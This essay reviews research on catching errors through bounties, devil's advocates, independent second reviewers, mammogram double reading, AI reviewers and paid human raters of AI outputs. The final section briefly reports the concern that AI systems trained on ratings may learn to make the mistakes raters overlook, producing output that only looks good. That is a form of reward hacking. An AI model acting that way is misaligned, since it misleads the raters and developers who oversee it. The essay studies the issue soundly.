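The ERROR project, based at the University of Bern, applies the idea to science by paying reviewers to look for mistakes in highly cited papers. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, the project has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend over four years. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of any errors they find. The bonus can reach 2,500 francs for errors that lead to something like a major correction or a retraction.

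ERROR should produce fewer false alarms than a software bounty because its reviewers get a basic fee for a careful check even if the paper is sound, while bug hunters are paid only if they find something. ERROR reviewers also don't have to race to report an error first. The bonus still gives them a reason to exaggerate, so somebody has to judge whether an alleged error is real and how much it matters. Software bounties need the same triage, but for an open queue of reports rather than one invited reviewer's findings per paper.

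The project's budget would cover 250 reviews at the full basic fee if nobody found anything, or about 70 if every reviewer earned the largest bonus, and the papers' authors are paid as well. In mid-2024, The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported one completed review and another 12 under way. One review can't show whether bonuses help people find more errors. To test that, the project could offer some reviewers only the flat fee and compare the errors they find with those found by bonus-eligible reviewers of the same papers.

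The papers are also an unusual sample. Authors have to agree to the check, partly because reviewers need their data and code. People who suspect a mistake in their own work, or whose files are disorganized, seem more likely to refuse. The project could therefore find few errors even if many remain in the papers it never checks.

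## Assigned devil's advocates and real dissenters

Committees can also assign someone to raise objections, a method older than bounties. From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, as Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

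People who disagree with a group often keep quiet. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research in which some real jurors voted with the majority although they privately preferred a different verdict. It also describes classic conformity experiments in which people sometimes went along with a majority that was wrong, but did this much less often when even one other person disagreed. An assigned advocate should be able to break the unanimity with little personal risk. The others might have ignored the evidence against the group's favourite option, but the advocate has to present it.

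An adversarial reviewer goes through the work again, alone, looking for faults, and may find an error that nobody had seen. A devil's advocate in a meeting may have found nothing new, and mainly affects what the others think about and are willing to say. Most of the experiments on assigned opponents study advocates in discussions.

An assigned advocate's objection is weaker evidence of an error than a sincere one. An auditor who says the sales figures look wrong has usually noticed something odd, whereas an advocate would object whether or not the figures were sound. Any improvement therefore has to come from what the rest of the group does with the advocate's objections.

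### The same arguments with and without the role

In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments that compared advocates with sincere dissenters who used exactly the same arguments.

In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and believed they were communicating with each other by computer, but the computer supplied all the messages. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Earlier tests had shown that people favoured a low figure, and every participant started below $150,000. The messages showed two of the others agreeing with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a high figure out of apparent conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

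Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated original thoughts from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most original thoughts and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

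Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect, and that people seem to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along". But she compares these people with those who faced a sincere dissenter. To show that an advocate makes people more entrenched, she would need to compare them with the groups in which nobody disagreed. Pain and suffering also has no correct price, so the experiment can't show whether balanced thinking led to better judgments. If the first impression is right, giving equal thought to the other side may only waste time.

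The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if people knew what she really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed her comments from a script. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to oppose what she argued, or known to match it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

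People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and scored higher on a measure that combined the quantity and quality of their solutions. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure.

The advocate who was known to believe her own arguments is the most informative case. She was still less effective than someone who said the same things unprompted, so uncertainty about what a devil's advocate really thinks can't be the only reason people discount her. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't hope to change her mind, and that performing an assigned task takes less courage than speaking up. Both explanations are plausible, but Nemeth proposed them after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test them.

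### Real disagreement when there is a right answer

Typing scripted comments is very different from arguing in person. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied face-to-face discussions of a problem with a correct answer. They had 135 groups of three students act as an airline's selection committee and choose one of four candidates for a pilot's job.

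Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good ones and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In a preliminary test, 71 students saw all ten attributes for each candidate, and 87% chose the best one. In most of the groups, however, each member saw only six attributes per candidate: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Something similar happens in an audit if one person knows that sales have risen and another knows that the factory has shrunk.

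The students studied their information alone and named the candidate they preferred. The researchers then put them into groups according to their preferences, and each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
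| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information rather than 54%. They were also less inclined to repeat points that supported their own preferences. Four of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts about the best candidate, and one of these stopped after comparing preferences. The study's statistical analysis suggests that disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the best candidate more.

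The evidence that disagreement alone helps is weaker than it looks in the table. If three of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen correctly instead of two, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Groups that disagreed but had no supporter of the best candidate were right 26% of the time, almost the same as the 25% expected from picking one of the four candidates at random. Assignment was also not fully random, because the researchers had to use people's existing preferences and formed groups that agreed whenever possible.

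Earlier results were mixed. In 1985, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement in some groups by giving their members conflicting information. Only 12% of these groups found the best answer, compared with 24% of groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the conflicting information often failed to produce the intended pattern of preferences, so the study was not a fair test.

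The benefit of having one member who prefers the right candidate is much clearer. These members had no more information than the others and couldn't prove their case alone, yet their groups chose correctly about six times in ten. This suggests that a group checking work is much more likely to catch an error if one member already suspects it and says so.

The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms. Every group that began in agreement on partial information had agreed on a wrong answer, so changing its mind could not introduce an error. But a persistent dissenter might persuade checkers who have correctly approved a sound set of accounts to change their minds. The groups with full information offer some reassurance. All 19 chose correctly, even though about a third of them had at least one member who preferred a weaker candidate, if the preliminary test is a guide. However, their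 members could see all the evidence, which checkers often can't.

### Comparing and combining the two

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) also compared devil's advocates with real dissenters directly. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups sought out information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected how confident people were.

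This result supports Nemeth's view that sincerity matters, and it comes from different researchers, who studied employees of companies and public organisations. However, looking at more opposing information is only a step towards a better decision, and people who feel less confident may reconsider good decisions as well as bad ones.

A group may be able to use both methods. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined people's tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate in some of them. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned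 advocate.

This may be because the role gave people who already disagreed a reason to keep pressing their case. If so, an advocate would be most useful where people have doubts but nobody wants to raise them. One example might be an audit team that has accepted a client's explanation and keeps reinterpreting new evidence to fit it. But giving up sooner is not always wiser, since some investments recover, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

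### The case for assigning the role

The usual evidence for devil's advocates is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments. Many of these compared devil's advocacy with an expert approach, in which decision-makers receive advice that no one challenges. Some also tested dialectical inquiry, in which the critic proposes a rival plan as well as raising objections. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both methods had improved group performance compared with the expert approach.

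Later reviews are also broadly favourable. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) covers 52 studies and concludes that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, but *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) used middle managers. In that study, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, though their members were less willing to accept those decisions.

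These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be less effective than a sincere one. People who hear a plan and a critique have more to think about than people who hear only the plan. The gain may come from what the critique contains, or from having a set procedure for discussing it, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out. Nemeth kept the arguments the same and changed only whether the speaker was playing a role.

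Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested assigned devil's advocates in teams whose members each held a different clue to the best solution. Teams with an advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. This result is more relevant to checking than evidence that advocates help teams list more ideas, because these teams had to uncover information that showed their first impression was wrong. But Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover.

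Teams with an advocate also had more personal conflict, which casts some doubt on the theory that assigning the role makes it safe to object. If colleagues resent the advocate anyway, the advocate may soften later objections. Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams already used to constructive criticism, although those teams probably have the least need for it.

The main practical advantage of an assigned advocate is that a manager can appoint one at any time. To create real disagreement, the manager has to know what people think before choosing the group, and a permanent board can't change its members for each decision. Dissenters also have to speak up, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend leaders who invite participation and groups that expect criticism. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that disagreement among students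 working together brought greater benefits when the group was socially accepting.

Even real disagreement does not always improve a team's work. The review *Conflict in intensive care units* cites meta-analyses that found only a weak overall link between disagreement about the task and team performance. The benefits were greater when the disagreement did not turn personal and when researchers judged the quality of a particular decision rather than the team's wider output.

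### Better discussion and errors found

These experiments measured thoughts, solutions, searches for information and choices. None of them measured how many planted errors people found in accounts, software, intelligence assessments or manuscripts with and without a devil's advocate. The results therefore give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for checking, and any claim that an advocate helps people find errors relies on analogy.

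The analogy works best when somebody has already noticed a problem. In the pilot experiment, the group members collectively knew all the facts that favoured the best candidate, and disagreement helped to bring them out. The same could happen on a review panel if one member has doubts about the statistics and another knows that the patients were unusual. If nobody has read the appendix containing the error, debate is unlikely to reveal it. Disagreement should therefore help people report the errors they have noticed more than it helps them find new ones, although an advocate who prepares thoroughly could do both.

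False alarms depend partly on how people choose the dissenter. An editor who invites a known opponent of a theory to review a paper on it will get sincere objections, but that reviewer may also find fault with sound work. The Catholic Church had abolished the traditional devil's advocate by the time it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, so it took this approach and invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, which is possible, but nobody can tell from one case.

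Listeners have to judge a dissenter's objections separately from the person making them. Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincerity makes an objection more persuasive, but a sincere critic can be wrong. A group that gives way to someone's persistence and bravery will correct more errors when that person is right, but will also reject more sound work when the person is mistaken.

### Arguing against one's own conclusion

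Checkers can also work without an opponent by looking for reasons why their own first judgment might be wrong, which psychologists call "considering the opposite". This instruction is more specific than telling people to be skeptical, because it directs them to look for evidence against their judgment.

The closest evidence on checking comes from medicine. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites research in which physicians diagnosed bias-prone cases more accurately when prompted to weigh alternatives instead of settling on the first plausible diagnosis. Accuracy is a better measure here than the number of thoughts or solutions. But the first answer is likely to be wrong in bias-prone cases, so reconsidering it has an obvious advantage. On routine cases, the same prompt might lead some physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis.

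Unlike most of the remedies, considering the opposite could reduce false alarms as well as misses. A reviewer can ask what would show that the result is wrong before approving a manuscript, and what would show that a passage is sound before objecting to it. An instruction to look only for faults would leave out the second question and would probably lead the reviewer to report errors on weaker evidence.

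Nemeth describes a more demanding version in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital researches a stock and decides to buy it, someone has to spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. She gives no figures on whether the practice has improved the firm's investments.

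The memo resembles an adversarial review more than a devil's advocate's speech, because the writer has several days to go back to the evidence and find something new. However, the writer works for the firm and knows how it reached its decision. If the original researchers missed something, the writer may miss it for the same reason.

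## Independent second reviewers

A second reviewer who works without seeing the first one's findings helps only to the extent that the two miss different errors, because adding a reviewer doesn't make either person better at checking.

### How much a second reviewer adds

If a reviewer finds an error with chance p, he or she misses it with chance 1 − p. Two reviewers who work independently both miss it with chance (1 − p)², and n reviewers all miss it with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

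1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *BMJ*'s untrained reviewers, p was about 0.29. According to the formula, two such reviewers would find 49% of the errors and three would find 64%.

This is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every error is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that reviewers have a 50% chance of finding each error in one half of the set and only a 7.3% chance of finding each error in the other half. A single reviewer still finds 29% on average, but extra reviewers add less:

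| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 29% |
| Two | 49% | 45% |
| Three | 64% | 54% |
| Ten | 97% | 77% |

For two reviewers, the shortfall equals the variance of p across the errors. Here each error's p is about 0.21 above or below the average, so the variance is about 0.046 and the shortfall is about 4.6 percentage points. The second reviewer spends much of their time finding easy errors that the first has already found. If an error is hard because nobody on the panel knows enough statistics to see it, adding more people with the same training will barely help, but adding a statistician might.

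The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each reviewer objects to 10% of sound passages and the editor accepts an objection from any of them, the false-alarm rate is 19% with two reviewers and 27% with three. A single reviewer could also reach 19% by objecting more readily, and would then find about 44% of the errors. At the same false-alarm rate, two reviewers find 49% if all errors are equally hard to find, but only 45% if half are easy and half are hard. In the second case, a single reviewer could get nearly all of the gain from adding another reviewer by objecting more readily.

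That comparison assumes reviewers raise false alarms independently. If the same odd-looking passages mislead both reviewers, the pair's false-alarm rate will be below 19%, and adding the second reviewer will look more worthwhile.

An editor could cut false alarms by acting only when both reviewers object. If the reviewers were independent and all errors were equally hard to find, this would reduce the false-alarm rate to 1%, but it would also reduce the hit rate to 8%. Another option is arbitration, in which a third person settles each disagreement.

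### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two independent lists of errors can also help estimate how many errors remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a hit rate of 50%. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20. In general, where the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and have m in common,

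total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so they probably both missed about four.

The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard as before. Each reviewer finds about 29, and about 13 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 64. The pair has found about 45 errors, so an editor would conclude that about 20 remain, but the real number is 55. The reviewers look more thorough than they are because their large overlap comes mainly from noticing the same easy errors.

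False alarms push the estimate in the other direction, because a mistaken objection from only one reviewer lengthens that reviewer's list without adding to the overlap. Somebody has to remove the false alarms before applying the formula.

### Adding a statistician

The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* has tested adding a reviewer with different expertise to the usual panel. An early trial with 43 manuscripts found improvements on several secondary measures but no clear effect on the main one. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, then randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to four groups. One group had the usual two clinical reviewers, the second also had a statistical reviewer, the third had clinical reviewers who received suggested reporting guidelines, and the fourth had both additions.

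Two evaluators who did not know which group each manuscript was in scored it before and after review. They rated 36 aspects of the manuscript from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180. The 115 manuscripts in the main analysis started at an average of 84.5. The two groups without a statistical reviewer gained an average of 4.5 and 4.7 points, while the two with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points and the suggested guidelines added 0.9.

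The published 95% confidence intervals (4.3 to 6.7 for the statistical reviewer and −0.3 to 2.1 for the guidelines) look too narrow. Given the number of manuscripts and the reported standard deviation of 6.4 points, they seem to extend only one standard error on each side, which would make them 68% intervals. The 95% intervals would be about 3.2 to 7.8 for the statistical reviewer and about −1.4 to 3.2 for the guidelines. The statistical reviewer still had a clear effect, and the guidelines may have had a small one that the trial could not detect.

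The statistical reviewer was added to two others, so some of the benefit could have come from having a third reviewer, whatever their expertise. Two of the three largest gains were in quantitative methods and study design, which suggests that expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and any careful reader can comment on those.

The guidelines arrived with a standard letter, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used them. The reminder emails that other journals tested later had the same weakness. CONSORT, one of the guidelines, covers randomized trials, which only three of the 115 manuscripts reported.

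Bruce and colleagues combined the two *Medicina Clínica* trials and estimated that a statistical reviewer improves the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Both trials come from one journal and scored how well authors reported their research. They did not count how many errors the statisticians found or how many of their objections were mistaken.

The journal then combined the remedies. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), had a senior statistician check each of 92 manuscripts against the relevant reporting guideline and write a review listing what was missing. The journal sent authors his review for only 51 of the manuscripts, chosen at random. On average, a review made 13.5 suggestions and took 69 minutes, including reading the manuscript.

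The manuscripts' overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, rose by 0.55 points with the extra review and by 0.27 without it. After adjustment for initial differences, the difference between the groups was 0.25 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), which could be due to chance. Four manuscripts in the control group received the extra review by mistake. Grouping manuscripts by the reviews they actually received raises the estimate to 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63), but that comparison is no longer fully randomized. By a simpler measure, 22 of the 51 manuscripts with the extra review improved, compared with 8 of the other 41.

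Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers, probably in part because some requests came too late. An author revising a paper can easily add the dates of data collection, but can't justify a sample size that nobody planned in advance. Cobo and colleagues also suspect that authors with a long list of requests do less about each one.

### Double reading of mammograms

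Breast screening provides much better data on hits and false alarms, because later diagnoses show which women had cancer. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, or breast X-ray. A reader who suspects cancer recommends recalling the woman for further tests.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands. The second reader could not see the first reader's decision, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader asked for it. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. About 13% of these extra recalls found a cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls, so the extra recalls produced more false alarms for each cancer found.

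Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe another Dutch study, by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which compared second readers who could see the first decision with others who could not. The figures from both studies give these values of d′ (discrimination), counting cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings as misses:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
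|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen: first reader alone | 71% | 2.4% | 2.54 |
| Coolen: two readers, blinded | 81% | 2.9% | 2.76 |
| Klompenhouwer: two readers, not blinded | 76% | 2.2% | 2.70 |
| Klompenhouwer: two readers, blinded | 83% | 2.6% | 2.90 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers, and recalling more women explains only part of that gain. If the first readers had lowered their criterion until they raised as many false alarms as the pair, they would have found only about 26 more. But the extra cancers may have mattered less than those the first reader found. Among invasive cancers, 59% of those that only the second reader found were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first reader found. Some of these low-grade cancers might never have harmed the woman.

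England instead sends disagreements to a third reader or a group. Cooper and colleagues analysed 1,119,191 screenings there. In 34% of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. In that blinded group, the first readers alone would have recalled 19,456 women and the second readers 18,103. After arbitration, the programme recalled only 15,149 women and found 3,355 cancers, compared with 3,066 among the women the first readers wanted to recall and 3,226 among those the second readers did. The two readers and the arbitrators together therefore found more cancers with fewer false alarms than either set of readers alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of arbitration, because nobody tested the women the arbitrators decided not to recall, and some of them may have had cancer.

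Second readers who could see the first reader's decision tended to copy it. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Copying matters in England because cases usually skip arbitration when the two readers agree. Blinding the second reader was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% of women compared with 4.16%) and almost the same hit rate (82.4% compared with 82.6%).

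The comparison was not randomized. The first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier decision to copy. Centres that use blinding may simply have more experienced readers. The results were similar at six centres that used both methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The results from the two countries suggest that the benefit of blinding depends on what happens when readers disagree. In the Netherlands, where one reader's request was enough to recall a woman, blinding was associated with more cancers found and more false alarms. In England, it was associated with fewer false alarms. The two sets of results don't fit together perfectly, though. Unblinded reading would miss more cancers in the Netherlands if second readers were less likely to request a recall after seeing that the first reader had found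 nothing. The English second readers showed no sign of this. At a first screening, they asked to recall about 2.3% of the women in whom the first reader had found nothing, whether or not they were blinded.

The English figures also show that capture–recapture can badly underestimate how many cancers both readers miss. In the blinded group, both readers had wanted to recall 2,937 of the women with detected cancers, so the formula gives a total of about 3,368 cancers, only 13 more than the programme found. Over the next three years, doctors diagnosed cancer in 724 women whom the programme had not recalled. Many of these cancers must have been invisible or absent at the screening, and arbitrators had probably dismissed some that one reader had spotted. But even if only one in ten was visible and missed by both readers, that makes about 72 missed cancers, more than five times as many as the formula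 suggests. Most cancers that one expert can see are also visible to the other, so the overlap between their findings reveals almost nothing about the cancers they both miss.

### When the second check is not independent

Hospitals also have a second nurse check the drug and dose before a patient receives a medicine that can do serious harm at the wrong dose. An independent check requires the second nurse to work out the dose alone from the prescription. Often, though, the first nurse prepares the syringe and says what it contains, so the second nurse only confirms an answer. If the first nurse has misplaced a decimal point, hearing the wrong dose may make it seem right. The second check may then add little to the chance of catching the error, even though the hospital's records show two checks.

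Reviewers who never see each other's findings may still check less carefully if they know that someone else will check too. Finding an error makes a difference only if nobody else would have caught it. A colleague who finds 29% of errors reduces the expected value of a reviewer's own search by 29%, and three such colleagues reduce it by 64%. A busy reviewer might reasonably spend the time on something else.

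A moderate loss of effort could cancel much of the benefit of a second reviewer. If working in a pair reduced each reviewer's hit rate from 29% to 20%, the pair would find 36% of errors instead of 49%. At about 15.5% each, they would do no better than one reviewer alone at full effort.

Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their readers might have read differently without a second reader to catch their mistakes. If the first readers were less careful because they had one, the study overstates how many cancers a single reader would miss. But people may also take more care when they expect a colleague to see their decision. Cooper and colleagues suggest that expecting this might have changed how the first readers behaved in England, though they can't separate its effect from differences between centres.

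To discourage two reviewers from relying on each other, a journal could compare their reports and tell each reviewer which errors only the other found. It could also give them separate tasks, such as assigning the statistics to one and the clinical reasoning to the other. Neither could then leave a task to the other, but only one person would check each part of the paper.

### AI as the second reader

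AI systems can now act as a cheap extra reviewer. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers that had already passed human review. The checker first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations or references to tables. The same model then makes a second pass to try to remove false alarms, but this pass can't recover errors that the first one missed.

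The researchers examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. That is about 4.4 confirmed mistakes and 0.9 false alarms per paper. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or confuse a typical reader. In one paper, a single mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

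The false alarms often came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. Unusual notation also caused false alarms, even when authors had defined it clearly.

The researchers measured the hit rate separately by inserting 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of the errors. It did best on mathematics and formulas (67%) and worst on references to other parts of the paper (54%).

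Precision depends on how many errors there are to find as well as on the false-alarm rate, so it would fall if the same checker examined cleaner papers. Nobody counted the sound passages that the checker left unflagged, so the study gives no d′. In all 60 papers, the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake. The people who confirmed the flags could also see the checker's reasoning, which may have influenced them as a first reader's decision influences an unblinded second reader.

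Outside experts have reached a similar figure for broader criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They considered 82% to 86% of the criticisms from each of three AI reviewers correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst.

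In the same study, an AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human raised 26%. An AI reviewer therefore seems to overlap with a human about as little as a second human would. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the experts judged 82% of these correct.

Adding a second AI system is less useful. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms in pairs, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers could raise at most five points each, and two short lists produce far fewer mismatched pairs than two long ones. The AI reviewers still repeated each other much more than the humans did.

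In an experiment with planted errors, pooling AI systems caught more errors than the best system alone, but the systems tended to miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. If the 11 systems in his main results had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been less than 2%, but seven errors did. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

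All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they used. Human reviewers also struggle with omissions, so adding an AI system may still leave them undetected. A checklist would address this problem more directly for both human reviewers and AI systems.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and an editor would have to sort through them. Many may be about real problems that were already in the papers. But the systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so part of their advantage may come from a lower threshold for commenting.

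AI systems that write a full review do much worse than these figures suggest. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test of several such systems on 115 papers, each with one inserted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. It sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. By contrast, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single request, found more than half of 29 errors in equations and proofs. The errors differed, so the gap doesn't prove that a narrow task works better, but it would be unwise to assume that a general AI review includes a careful search for errors.

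Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the AI system should flag possible mistakes and human reviewers should then judge whether they are real and how much they matter. This form of arbitration should remove many false alarms, but reviewers who look only at the flagged passages will find none of the errors that the system missed. They could keep the two checks independent by reading the paper before they see the system's list. If a reviewer who finds 29% of errors and a system that finds 60% missed errors independently of each other, they would together find about 71%. The true figure would probably be lower, because some errors are hard for both to find.

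## Paying, training and instructing raters of AI outputs

AI developers use human ratings to train and test their systems. In a common task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then uses its predictions to reward the system for answers people would prefer. In other tasks, the rater judges a single answer, or one sentence of it, for example by deciding whether it is true.

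A peer reviewer may spend two hours on one manuscript, while a rater can rate 25 sentences in an hour. Some raters are paid by the hour and others by the task. Neither kind of pay depends on whether the ratings are right, and paying by the task also rewards rushing. Developers can correct for this more easily than journals can, because they can mix in gold questions, which have known answers. They can then base pay on the results or show raters which errors they missed.

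However, developers train AI systems to get good ratings, so later versions make fewer of the mistakes that raters catch but still make the ones they overlook. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable feedback can reward output that only looks good.

### A bonus for accuracy

The same study tested whether paying for accuracy helps. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They measured the accuracy of people without this training, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. After finishing a short tutorial and passing a quiz, these participants looked things up online and decided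 whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers paid them by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so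 the gain may be smaller on new ones.

These 280 hard sentences were the test for the bonus. Some raters could double their pay by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% of them right:

| Accuracy without AI help | Hourly pay only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All hard sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Sentences the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Sentences the AI got right | 71.3% | about 70% |

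The study does not report the last figure in the table, but it follows from the other two. The overall gain of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance (p = .302). The gain on sentences the AI got wrong only just reached statistical significance (p = .049), and the researchers made several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. If this gain is real, the bonus helped raters on the sentences where a developer most needs them. It is just as likely that chance helped the bonus group on some sentences and hurt it on others.

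Raters with the bonus also took longer over each sentence. The bonus therefore seems to have increased effort but improved accuracy little or not at all, which would make sense if the raters were already doing about as well as they could.

The terms of the bonus may also have weakened it. Suppose a rater has a 67% chance of getting each sentence right. If she stops after six sentences, she has about a 36% chance of reaching the 80% threshold by luck. If she rates 36, roughly the average number per person in the main experiments, her chance falls to about 6%. A bonus like this does little to motivate someone who is far from the threshold and plans to do a full session.

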